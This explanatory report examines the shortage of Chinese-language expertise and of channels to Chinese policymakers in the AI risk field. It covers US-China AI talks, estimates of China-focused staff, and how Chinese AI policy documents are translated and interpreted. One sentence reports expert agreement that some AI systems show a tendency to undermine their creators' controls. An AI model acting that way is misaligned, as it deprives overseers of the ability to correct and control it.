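# The shortage of Chinese-language expertise and of channels to Chinese policymakers in the AI risk field

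## Why AI risk work needs people who can read and reach China

The AI risk field is the people and organisations whose declared aim is to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that AI systems may escape human control, that people may use AI to build biological or nuclear weapons, and that AI may worsen relations between armed states. Most of the field works in English, largely from the United States and Britain. Few of its organisations employ anyone who reads Chinese policy documents in the original, and fewer still can reach the officials and scientists who shape AI policy in China.

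Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, with China slightly behind at the cutting edge. China therefore matters to the AI risk field, because rules that bind only American companies would not cover the other leading group of developers.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on jobs aimed at large global problems, also makes an argument from incentives throughout its career review *China-related AI safety and governance*. A country that acts cautiously, for instance by slowing its own laboratories, bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk. Economists call this a public goods problem and expect too little caution when each party decides alone. Rivalry gives companies or governments a further reason to skimp on safety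 if they believe that the first to build advanced AI will get most of the gains. 80,000 Hours concludes that safe development may require unprecedented international coordination.

This argument has weaknesses, some of which 80,000 Hours concedes in its notes. A company that enters a market second can learn from the leader's research. In pharmaceuticals and other industries, regulation and legal liability can keep a race to be first from compromising safety. But regulators and courts mostly work within one country, and it is less clear what would protect safety in a race between two rival states.

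Many safeguards, such as a laboratory's tests of its own models, need no foreign consent. But a warning line for AI accidents needs a Chinese counterpart, and a limit on military uses will not last long if only one country's military observes it. Some of this cooperation does not require an agreement to stop or slow down AI development. Gewirtz and Sheehan, in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), write that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about.

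Knowledge of China would be useful even if the talks came to nothing, because beliefs about China already shape the American argument over safety. Lim and Kok report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown and describing a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world. How much of a slowdown people will accept depends partly on how close they think Chinese laboratories are and what they expect Beijing to do, so someone has to check those beliefs against Chinese evidence.

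### Four abilities

"China expertise" loosely refers to four abilities: reading the documents, knowing which institution matters, getting a meeting, and being believed. People acquire them in different ways, and a person can easily have one without the others.

A case from September 2026 shows how carefully official statements need to be read. After a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China and a channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but in the AI risk field the word means AI far more capable than any human, so a specialist might well have wrongly concluded that the two presidents had agreed to discuss that. The text from China's State Council, the country's cabinet, has "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents" in the same places; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),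 a ChinaTechNews report, prints the two versions together. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to Berkowitz in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American choice of words, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

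Omissions from official statements can be as informative as their wording. After an earlier summit in Beijing, the White House fact sheet named rare earths, a group of metals vital to electronics, as a concern. China's main account of the meeting did not name them, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

The September comparison required no Chinese, since the State Council published an English version. Such comparisons are usually harder. 80,000 Hours reports that Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, has pointed out that translators quickly put Western coverage of AI into Chinese but don't do the same for Chinese coverage. A year in Beijing is also not enough to learn to read policy documents. *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours, estimated that a full-time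 student can reach conversational fluency in six to eighteen months, but that formal written Chinese takes at least several years of hard study.

An analyst who reads Chinese perfectly may still follow the wrong ministry. In September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce described talks held during the eighth round of China-US trade consultations as the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They were the first only within the trade consultations, since the two governments had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024. An analyst who followed only the ministries for science and industry could have missed the 2026 talks. A few days later, the Foreign Ministry told reporters that China was willing to keep talking but insisted that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua reported in *China is willing to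 maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Chinese research institutes also differ in their ties to the government. According to 80,000 Hours, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, most members of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy are retired government officials, and the Intellisia Institute is an independent think tank. A foreigner could not guess these differences from the names, but they directly affect whether a proposal made to one of these institutes has any chance of reaching a minister.

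Even governments sometimes fail to reach Chinese officials. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. A small research group in London or Berkeley has less to offer than a government and no embassy to request meetings for it, so it depends on people who have studied, worked or published with Chinese colleagues and whose messages get answered.

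Visitors may also not be believed. Two people whom Lim and Kok interviewed about the proposed warning system disagree on how much this matters. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, thinks that substance "will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua, thinks a warning system can start without strategic trust, because each side need only admit that they share certain vulnerabilities. Sun seems right about setting up the system, but whoever receives an alert must still judge whether it is honest, and would have to do so amid public disputes between the two governments. Less than two weeks before the proposal, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and Beijing had called the charge groundless.

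A single poorly translated term can also make people less likely to believe a speaker. 80,000 Hours gives examples from its own attempts to translate its ideas into Chinese. The first translation of "effective altruism", the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to, implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, closely resembles 生化危机, the title of a computer game. A scientist who hears the phrase for the first time may not take the speaker seriously.

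The specialist needs credibility at home as well as in China. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours warned that Western organisations struggle to use the judgement of someone who knows China well but has no standing among them. Building credibility in one place may damage it in the other. Close contact with Chinese nationals, for instance, can make an American security clearance harder to get.

The ability to read Chinese policy documents and the ability to reach people in China are sometimes found in different people. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of a well-known book on controlling AI, held a public dialogue with the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence at its 2021 conference. Russell's standing comes from his science, and he did not need a career in China studies to get a hearing. A good translator of Chinese policy papers may know the documents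 very well but have no contacts in Beijing. An organisation that hires one of these people fills part of its gap but still needs what the other can do.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomatic talks fall into tracks according to who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. Track II talks involve only private experts, such as academics, company researchers and former officials. Track 1.5 talks mix serving officials with private experts, and the officials often attend in a personal capacity.

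Only official (Track I) talks can commit a state. Unofficial tracks let people try out ideas that their governments have not approved, or explain a technical problem at length, but someone must then take the results to an official who will use them. A channel is a standing way to exchange information with Chinese officials, advisers or scientists, so a single conference does not count as one. In a channel, participants know how to contact one another after a meeting ends.

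The trade consultations of September 2026 were official (Track I) talks, while an international dialogue in Shanghai in 2025 was unofficial. According to 80,000 Hours, leading Chinese AI scientists and governance experts were among those at the dialogue who agreed that some AI systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' controls. This agreement did not bind any government, but it is better evidence of whether Chinese experts take loss of control seriously than a general declaration in favour of safe AI.

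The "Track II" label fits China a little awkwardly. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly all Chinese universities and think tanks have some affiliation with the government, and many have direct relationships with particular departments. A Chinese professor at a Track II meeting may therefore be much closer to policymakers than an American professor there. This makes the meeting more useful for reaching officials, but it probably also limits what the Chinese professor can say freely, and a visitor who does not know the institution will find it hard to tell a personal view from a government position.

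### From the 2018 guide to late 2026

Concern about the shortage in the AI risk field goes back at least to February 2018, when 80,000 Hours published its guide to China-Western coordination, which it has since edited. China had announced the previous summer that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The guide was for the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and supplied much of the early interest in AI risk. 80,000 Hours wrote that organisations in the movement struggled to find people who understood both their aims and China, and separately struggled to find people with connections to relevant Chinese experts.

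80,000 Hours guessed that the effective altruism movement needed at least ten people with good knowledge of the area within a few years, meaning at least three years spent studying these topics or living in China. Four would work on AI and the rest on subjects such as pandemics and foreign policy. It thought understanding was scarcer than money. It also advised against spreading effective altruism to the Chinese public, because a clumsy first message would be hard to take back and the authorities might blacklist an organisation permanently. It considered a few strong connections with experts safer.

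This is only suggestive evidence of a shortage. 80,000 Hours knew the organisations well, but it was also trying to recruit for them, and it offered no survey of vacancies or failed searches. It did not ask whether the organisations could have paid established China scholars outside the movement for the same knowledge.

The case for sending more people into this work is that the problem is neglected, meaning that few people work on it relative to its size. In theory, early entrants take the most valuable tasks, so one more person adds more to a small field than to one with thousands of people. In its current review, 80,000 Hours still calls the workforce on China-Western coordination "a very small number of people given the magnitude" of the problem, based on a 2021 estimate of about 100 full-time workers. But a small workforce does not prove that newcomers would achieve much. People may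 stay away because the work is nearly impossible or because it damages careers. 80,000 Hours partly accepts this objection. It expects the typical person on this path to have little impact, and recommends the path because of the less likely cases in which the impact is very large.

The guide covered pandemics, nuclear security and factory farming as well as AI, while the present review covers only AI. In the guide, 80,000 Hours wrote that no Chinese organisation worked explicitly on long-term AI safety. The review lists university laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai that publish research on the risks of frontier systems, and notes that a 2025 Chinese governance framework acknowledges loss of human control as a serious threat, so Western organisations have many more people to talk to, and more to read, than in 2018. The review also covers what can go wrong in much more detail, from trade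 restrictions on Chinese laboratories to the chance that a specialist's work speeds up the race it was meant to calm. Its rating is "sometimes recommended", depending on the person.

Recent diplomacy between the US and China has given the shortage practical consequences. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). By 17 November they had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The same week Washington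 tightened China's access to advanced chips, and the presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Officials still had to work out, in two languages, what counts as an incident and whom to call, and they would probably seek help from the same few specialists the AI risk field is trying to hire.

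## How many people in AI risk organisations work on China

Nobody has counted the people in the AI risk field whose main work is studying China's AI policy or dealing with Chinese counterparts. Published figures suggest there are between 25 and 100. The range is wide partly because the sources relied on guesses about both the size of the field and the share of it that works on China, and partly because people disagree about who should count.

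### The 80,000 Hours guess

The upper figure comes from 80,000 Hours, which guesses that fewer than 1,000 people in the world work full-time on AI governance (both research on how to regulate AI and the practical work of making policy). It also guesses that less than 10% of them are actively trying to improve coordination between China and the West. Together, these guesses give a total of fewer than 100 people, but in the next paragraph 80,000 Hours treats this upper limit as an estimate, writing that "only around 100 people" do this work full-time.

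A footnote gives the basis for the 10% figure. In October 2021, 80,000 Hours looked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, and the Partnership on AI, whose board now includes people from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Three of the 60 staff, affiliates and research fellows at the two organisations worked on China-related topics.

Three out of 60 is 5%, which would give 50 people in a field of 1,000. 80,000 Hours does not explain why it doubled this share, and may have wanted a cautious upper limit. The sample is also small. If 80,000 Hours had drawn the 60 people at random from the whole field, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to about 14%, or from 10 to 140 people. But the sample was not random, because it came from two organisations. A pair that included a specialist China group would have given a far higher share, and many other pairs would probably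 have given zero.

80,000 Hours also counted a broader category than the one it wanted to estimate. "China-related topics" would include an analyst who tracks Chinese chip factories to tighten American export controls, and few people would call that improving coordination. If any of the three did such work, even 5% is too high.

The count's age is probably a bigger problem. 80,000 Hours has updated the page, which now mentions a Chinese visa programme launched in October 2025, but the headcount still describes 2021. The organisations have changed a good deal since then. GovAI reported that it significantly expanded its research team in 2025, and its *Team* page for 2026 lists 60 staff, not counting affiliates. 80,000 Hours found the same number of people at both organisations combined, including affiliates.

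### McAleese's table of organisations

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is more recent and much more detailed. McAleese listed AI safety organisations and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each (two people who each spend half their working week on AI safety make one FTE). In September 2025 he estimated that the field had about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His text gives 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs, but the rows of his table add up to 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.

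McAleese did not record who works on China, but five of the 45 organisations deal with China by their nature. They are Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise for AI safety (8 FTEs); the Safe AI Forum, which arranges dialogues between scientists from different countries (8); the China AI Safety and Development Association (10); the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (5); and the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence (12). Together they have 43 of the 489 FTEs, or 8.8%.

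That share is similar to the "less than 10%" from 80,000 Hours, but the two measure different things. 80,000 Hours had asked how many people at two Western organisations worked on China. Four of the five organisations on McAleese's list, with 35 of the 43 FTEs, are Chinese. Their staff work on AI safety in China, much as GovAI's staff do in Britain and the United States, and most of them are not there to explain China to foreigners. The only Western organisation of the five is the Safe AI Forum, with 1.6% of the FTEs on the whole list. Any China analysts at GovAI (40 FTEs) or the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University (20 FTEs), are counted only in those organisations' totals.

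The entry for the China AI Safety and Development Association is the least certain. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the association describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Those institutes have their own premises and paid staff, but the association's Chinese name means "research network", and it was unclear at its launch in February 2025 who, if anyone, led it, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* A network of existing institutions may have no full-time staff of its own. Without the association's ten FTEs, the China share of the table falls to 33 out of 479, or 6.9%.

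McAleese's figure of eight people at the Safe AI Forum is better supported, since Harsimran described a team of nine in late 2025 in *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Operations Associate/Specialist*. But not all nine are China specialists. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that first housed the forum, has published short profiles of some of them. The executive director researched Chinese technology policy at GovAI and three other organisations (*Fynn Heide*), and a policy researcher has a master's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing (*Saad Siddiqui*). The head of events came from event production and cultural diplomacy (*Lilian Hughes*), and the post Harsimran advertised was in operations. The forum needs such staff to arrange meetings with Chinese scientists, but hiring more of them does not increase the number of people who can read Chinese regulations.

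In reply to readers' questions, McAleese said he had found organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. Readers found errors in both directions. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, put its technical safety staff at about 18 FTEs, where McAleese had 10. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs, or about six, did relevant work. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated in such cases.

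For China, the omissions from McAleese's table matter more than these errors. 80,000 Hours names five think tanks where a China analyst could usefully work on AI: the Carnegie Endowment, CSET, the Center for a New American Security, GovAI and the Brookings Institution. Only CSET and GovAI are in the table. The table also omits RAND, a large American research organisation, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with at least three researchers who cover China.

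### From shares to a range

The low end of the range, 25 people, is 5% of McAleese's 500 non-technical FTEs. The high end, 100 people, is 10% of the 1,000 people 80,000 Hours allowed for. Neither end is a firm limit, because the low end applies a 2021 share to a 2025 total and the high end treats two upper limits as measured values.

A slightly more careful estimate covers Western organisations alone. Without the five China organisations, McAleese's table has 446 FTEs. If 5% of them work on China, that makes 22. Adding eight at the Safe AI Forum and three at IAPS gives 33, not counting an unknown number at RAND, Carnegie and the others. This suggests that the true figure is more likely to be in the lower half of the range than near 100, though the estimate still relies on the same three people from 2021.

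The total was once far more uncertain. McAleese estimated 100 FTEs in non-technical AI safety for 2022, and at about the same time 80,000 Hours allowed for nearly 1,000 people in AI governance. Five per cent of McAleese's estimate would have been five FTEs. The two estimates probably covered different groups, since an official who regulates facial recognition works on AI governance but not necessarily on catastrophic risk. The field has also grown. McAleese found 45 researchers who had tagged themselves "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. If the China share had held steady, the number of China-focused staff would have grown several-fold, but nobody has checked.

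Newer estimates do not help much in counting the people who work on China. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, well below McAleese's estimate of 1,100. Olson gave no figure for China.

### What current staff pages show

Staff pages can be used to check the share without a survey, provided that the counting rule is clear. The strictest simple rule is to count only people with "China" in their job title. None of GovAI's 60 staff has such a title. CSET's *Our Team* page lists 56 people, seven of whom are non-resident or affiliates. Among the other 49, only Huey-Meei Chang, the Senior China S&T (science and technology) Specialist, has one. That makes one in 109 across the two organisations, or just under 1%.

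This count is almost certainly too low, because looser rules would include more people at CSET. William Hannas's title is Lead Analyst, but according to his one-line description he studies Chinese technology transfer. Ben Murphy, the translation manager, is fluent in Mandarin, studied in Taipei and Fujian, and spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, according to his CSET page. According to CSET's list of press appearances, Sam Bresnick, a research fellow, has commented on US-China talks about military AI, and Helen Toner, now the executive director, has commented on meetings between the two governments.

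| Who counts at CSET | People | Share of 49 resident staff |
|---|---|---|
| "China" in the job title | 1 | 2% |
| Also a mention of China in the one-line description | 2 | 4% |
| Also the translation manager, who is fluent in Mandarin | 3 | 6% |
| Also the two staff members who comment on China in the press | 5 | 10% |

The share for the same 49 people can range from 2% to 10%, depending on how they are counted. That spread is wider than the gap between the two shares used for the range. The last row may overcount, because Toner runs a think tank and can give China only part of her time. It could also leave out Mandarin readers whose descriptions don't mention the language.

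CSET is also unrepresentative of the field. It calls itself the world's largest research organisation working on AI policy, and says that foreign-language proficiency was among the skills it sought from the beginning. Most AI risk organisations never set out to hire people for their language skills, so their shares are probably lower.

Counting by job title misses everyone at IAPS who works on China. Oliver Guest and Clarissa Koh both have the title "Researcher", but Guest works on China's international engagement and technology policy (IAPS, *Oliver Guest*) and Koh covers the AI landscape in China (IAPS, *Clarissa Koh*). Karson Elmgren, a senior researcher on the same team, focuses on China and previously worked at RAND, CSET and OpenAI (Institute for Security and Technology, *Karson Elmgren*).

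GovAI's count of zero may also be too low, because its staff page gives most researchers a title such as "Research Scholar" and no subject. Fynn Heide had that title when he studied Chinese AI policy there, and Siddiqui looked for areas of Chinese-Western cooperation as a GovAI winter fellow. Only about half of the 60 staff hold research posts. The rest manage, recruit or run the office, and counting them in the total makes any specialism look rarer than it is among researchers.

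### Who should count

Job titles also miss people who are not permanent staff. Julia Chen, a freelance researcher with advanced Mandarin and six years of work in Beijing, lists the Simon Institute and The Future Society among her current and former clients. Both are in McAleese's table, but she would not be on either payroll. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese. As a fellow at GovAI, he had studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI. Fellows like Duff may leave within months, but until then they do the work that a count of China expertise is meant to include. Small specialist groups are easy to miss as well. McAleese's table omits the Oxford China Policy Lab, which a former American diplomat in China co-founded and directs, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's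 *Kayla Blomquist*.

Adding all these people up would overstate the total, because some of them appear more than once. Guest works at IAPS, is an affiliate of the Safe AI Forum and co-wrote a Carnegie Endowment study with Elmgren, who is also at IAPS (Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025)). Brian Tse, the founder and head of Concordia AI, is one of GovAI's 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior manager at Concordia, is also a research affiliate at Oxford (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Kwan Yee Ng*). 80,000 Hours included affiliates in its 2021 sample, so combining its method with McAleese's table could easily count Tse twice.

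A larger dispute concerns researchers in China. One of McAleese's readers objected that his technical list omitted many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. Only one of the list's 70 entries, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, is in China. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) identified 11 key Chinese research groups and counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems. 80,000 Hours names eight Chinese think tanks and university centres that do AI-related work and says they have thousands of members. Most of those members presumably don't work on catastrophic risk, but counting even a small fraction of them would significantly change a worldwide total of under 1,000.

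Including these groups would make the field look much better supplied with people who read Chinese, since nearly everyone in them does. It would do less to relieve the shortage that Western organisations complain of, because an alignment researcher in Beijing already has a job that doesn't involve explaining new regulations to a think tank in Washington. Explaining Chinese work to foreigners is part of Concordia AI's purpose, so it makes sense to count Concordia but not a university laboratory. An older post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, describes a Chinese founder who paid for a technical alignment group himself because he could not navigate Western nonprofit funding, a problem that a go-between might have helped with. The post attributes the slow growth of the Chinese field mainly to a lack of people who can work in both the Chinese and Western communities.

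General China specialists are the other large group outside the counts. In 2022 Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter, estimated that about 700 people outside the US government did research on China for a living. His article's summary places them in the United States but then refers to "the 600", while the body gives 700 in a sentence about academics around the world. He lists 15 senior fellows and two dozen research assistants at the most influential Washington think tanks, perhaps 50 people at federally funded research centres such as RAND, another 100 at military universities and 250 academics. These groups total about 440, or 540 with the 100 he adds for private companies, which is still below both figures.

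Schneider warned that some of his numbers could be off by a factor of two. His estimate of 250 academics, for example, started from a programme that had trained 20 China scholars every two years for 15 years, which would come to about 150 people. The other 100 seem to be his guess at how many similar scholars the programme had missed.

Even 540 is more than five times the highest estimate for the AI risk field, but the numbers are much smaller for specific subjects. Schneider counted 20 researchers studying the Chinese military, a dozen studying decision-making at the top of the Communist Party and five working on semiconductor policy. He gave no figure for AI, and thought very few of the whole group aimed to reduce catastrophic risk.

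How much these specialists reduce the shortage depends on what an AI risk organisation needs from them. Someone like Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, could explain how Beijing is likely to respond to an American proposal without knowing how laboratories test a model for dangerous abilities. To assess a Chinese technical standard on such tests, the organisation would need someone who knew both subjects, or two experts, one in each, willing to work together. The headcounts don't show whether organisations could pay established scholars for this help.

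Some engineers and technical researchers in AI risk organisations are native readers of Chinese, but none of the published counts includes them. If one in ten of McAleese's 600 technical FTEs read Chinese, a share chosen only for illustration, that would make 60 people, more than twice the low estimate for China-focused staff. Some could already check a translation or summarise a paper from a Chinese laboratory. They should not be counted as China-focused staff, because their employers hired them for other work and fluency alone does not qualify them to analyse policy. Still, an organisation with several of them has some ability to read Chinese sources.

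Counting by job title therefore leaves out the three researchers at IAPS, while counting everyone who reads Chinese would include an engineer who has never opened a policy document. A better count would include people whose work is mainly about China and record separately whether they read Chinese, since an analyst can work on China full time using English translations. Staff pages rarely give enough detail to do this, so the range cannot be narrowed much without asking people directly.

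The size of the shortage also depends on how many people the field needs, so a better count alone would not measure it. Among these sources, only the 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours gives a target, which is four China specialists for AI. The field has probably met that target, since IAPS alone now has three such researchers. But 80,000 Hours set it when there was far less Chinese AI policy to read and no plan for a channel for AI incidents that would need staff, and it has not published a new one. Schneider wanted a funder to pay for a survey of research and talent in China studies as a whole. A similar survey of AI risk organisations could record how many hours a week each employee spends on China, who can read a State Council document unaided, and what work the organisation dropped because nobody could do so.

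## How Chinese AI policy documents are found, translated and interpreted

Before an AI risk organisation can use a Chinese policy document, someone has to find it, translate it into English, judge how much authority it carries and work out how it differs from earlier texts. Knowing Chinese well is enough for only some of these tasks.

### Finding a document

On 14 September 2026 TC260, a Chinese standards committee, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of a national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported the release that evening and credited the WeChat account of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet and AI. Anyone who followed that account in Chinese had the news the same day. Two days later, an English editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*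 (2026) attributed the framework to "the Chinese government", which makes it sound as if the cabinet had issued it.

Inconsistent names make documents harder to find. TC260 calls itself National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity in English, but other English sources call it the National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee or the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, and a search for one name can easily miss the others. DigiChina found two websites that use the same Chinese name for the China AI Safety and Development Association but different English names. A single document can also have two titles. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, has "blue book" and January 2026 on its cover but "research report" and 2025 on its title page.

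The main policy texts are free on the websites of the CAC and TC260, but foreigners have lost access to some other sources. In April 2023 CNKI, the largest database of Chinese academic writing, suspended many foreign institutions' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Wind, a financial data company, and Qichacha, which sells company records, restricted foreign users at around the same time. These restrictions hurt research on Chinese companies and experts more than work on policy texts, but they show that foreigners can lose access to an open source at short notice.

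### Translators and digests

CSET produces the most careful translations. An outside agency does the translation and CSET's translation manager edits it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's translation of the national standard for generative AI services, opens with a note on how the final text differs from an earlier draft. It keeps difficult Chinese terms in brackets and links to an archived copy of the original. One footnote explains that the word for "foreign" covers everything outside mainland China, so a rule on mixing foreign and domestic training data treats a website in Taiwan or Hong Kong as foreign.

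This care takes time. TC260 uploaded the standard on 30 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. CSET's translation is dated 28 May 2026, eleven months after the upload.

DigiChina, a Stanford University project, publishes translations and short analyses, and can do so quickly. Its article on the China AI Safety and Development Association came out five days before the association's launch event. ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, translates and summarises Chinese writing about AI, including journalism and commentary that official translators ignore.

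The most useful digest for the AI risk field is probably Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In most items, the staff separate a document's background, its content and what they think it implies. They also work quickly, and published a brief on Framework 3.0 nine days after its release. But the newsletter depends on very few people. According to its post list, Gabriel Wagner wrote or co-wrote all eight signed posts from May to October 2026, five of them with Erik Lindblad. Concordia AI also joined TC260's working group on AI safety in 2026, which should help it understand the standards but might make it slower to criticise them.

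Flagship Chinese documents on AI now appear in English, so Ding's complaint that little Chinese writing on AI reaches English readers no longer applies to them. TC260 published an English text with all three versions of its framework. Concordia AI's newsletter links to official English versions of a 2025 white paper on arms control and an expert report from the World Internet Conference.

It still seems true of most other material. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* relies mostly on Chinese speeches and articles that nobody had promoted in English, and says that Chinese researchers closely follow the debate on X. Official translations are also selective, because the issuer chooses what to translate. Someone who read only those translations could have studied the framework's warnings about loss of control without learning that a 58-page CAICT report from November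 2025 gave that risk only a "medium-low" priority.

### How binding each kind of document is

| Kind of document | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Revised Cybersecurity Law | Binding, but its AI clause adds no new duties |
| Regulation from the CAC and ministries | Rules on AI companions, in force July 2026 | Binding on companies |
| State Council plan | "AI+" plan, August 2025 | Sets tasks for ministries and local governments |
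| National standard | Requirements for generative AI services, in force November 2025 | Voluntary in form, but matters for launching a model |
| Technical document | AI Safety Governance Framework | Not binding, but can lead to standards |
| Think-tank report or scholars' draft law | CAICT's reports; Nanjing University's "AI Basic Law" | None, though officials may borrow from it |
| Leader's speech | Xi Jinping in Shanghai, July 2026 | Not law, but officials adopt its wording |

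A document's rank is a poor guide to its effect. The Cybersecurity Law ranks highest in the table, yet according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, its new clause on AI works mainly as a policy signal. The standard for generative AI ranks far lower, and the GB/T at the start of its number marks it as recommended, not compulsory. But the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and official language, points out that a company must file any model with the CAC before legally launching it, and that the model must meet the regulator's standards. A developer of a public chatbot can hardly treat those standards as optional. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. Both may be right, if officials check a model's answers at filing but seldom inspect its training data.

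Drafts need particular care because the final rules can be looser in some respects and stricter in others. The CAC's December 2025 draft rules on AI companions covered all "human-like" AI. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final version of April 2026 covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and it drops a requirement for a human to take over the conversation in emergencies such as a risk of suicide. It is stricter on child protection, with a complete ban on virtual partners for minors.

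Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have published model AI laws. These are not government drafts, but in translation they look much like bills. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and in April 2026 two articles in state media argued against passing one soon.

Speeches matter because officials repeat them in policy documents. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Xi's call in July 2026 for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Two months later, TC260 put the same four items, in the same order, into the principle on loss of control in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The passage is therefore better evidence that Xi backs the idea than of what the committee's engineers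 think, but a reader who did not know the speech might take it for the committee's own proposal.

### *Anquan*: safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". CSET uses "safety" for preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and "security" for preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage. It chose "safety" for most of the generative AI standard because the drafters mainly discuss accidents. Official translations do not settle which word to use, since the drafters put "security" in the standard's English title, while TC260, which administers the standard, calls its framework a "safety" framework in English.

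The choice between "safety" and "security" changes what a reader expects to find. The standard requires that at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks. The China Media Project notes that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of that list. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. To someone in the AI risk field, "safety requirements" suggests tests of whether a model can help build weapons or evade human control, so a headline reporting that Chinese models must pass safety tests would be accurate but quite misleading. "Security" would also mislead, by suggesting hackers and spies, and a safety researcher might not open the document.

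*Anquan* has a third meaning, political stability, which neither English word conveys well. DigiChina notes that the term is loaded in official language because balancing security with development is one of Xi's core messages. It covers a very wide range of risks, including some that few English speakers would call AI safety risks, such as American export controls. TC260's Framework 3.0 lists as an *anquan* risk the danger that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

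This ambiguity underlies a dispute over how similar Chinese and Western views are. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on *anquan*, which its English version called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." The China Media Project objects that ten of the signatories also helped to write the standards that put political control first. It asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave stock answers about government support for minorities and named no programmes. The third recommended some but added official talking points.

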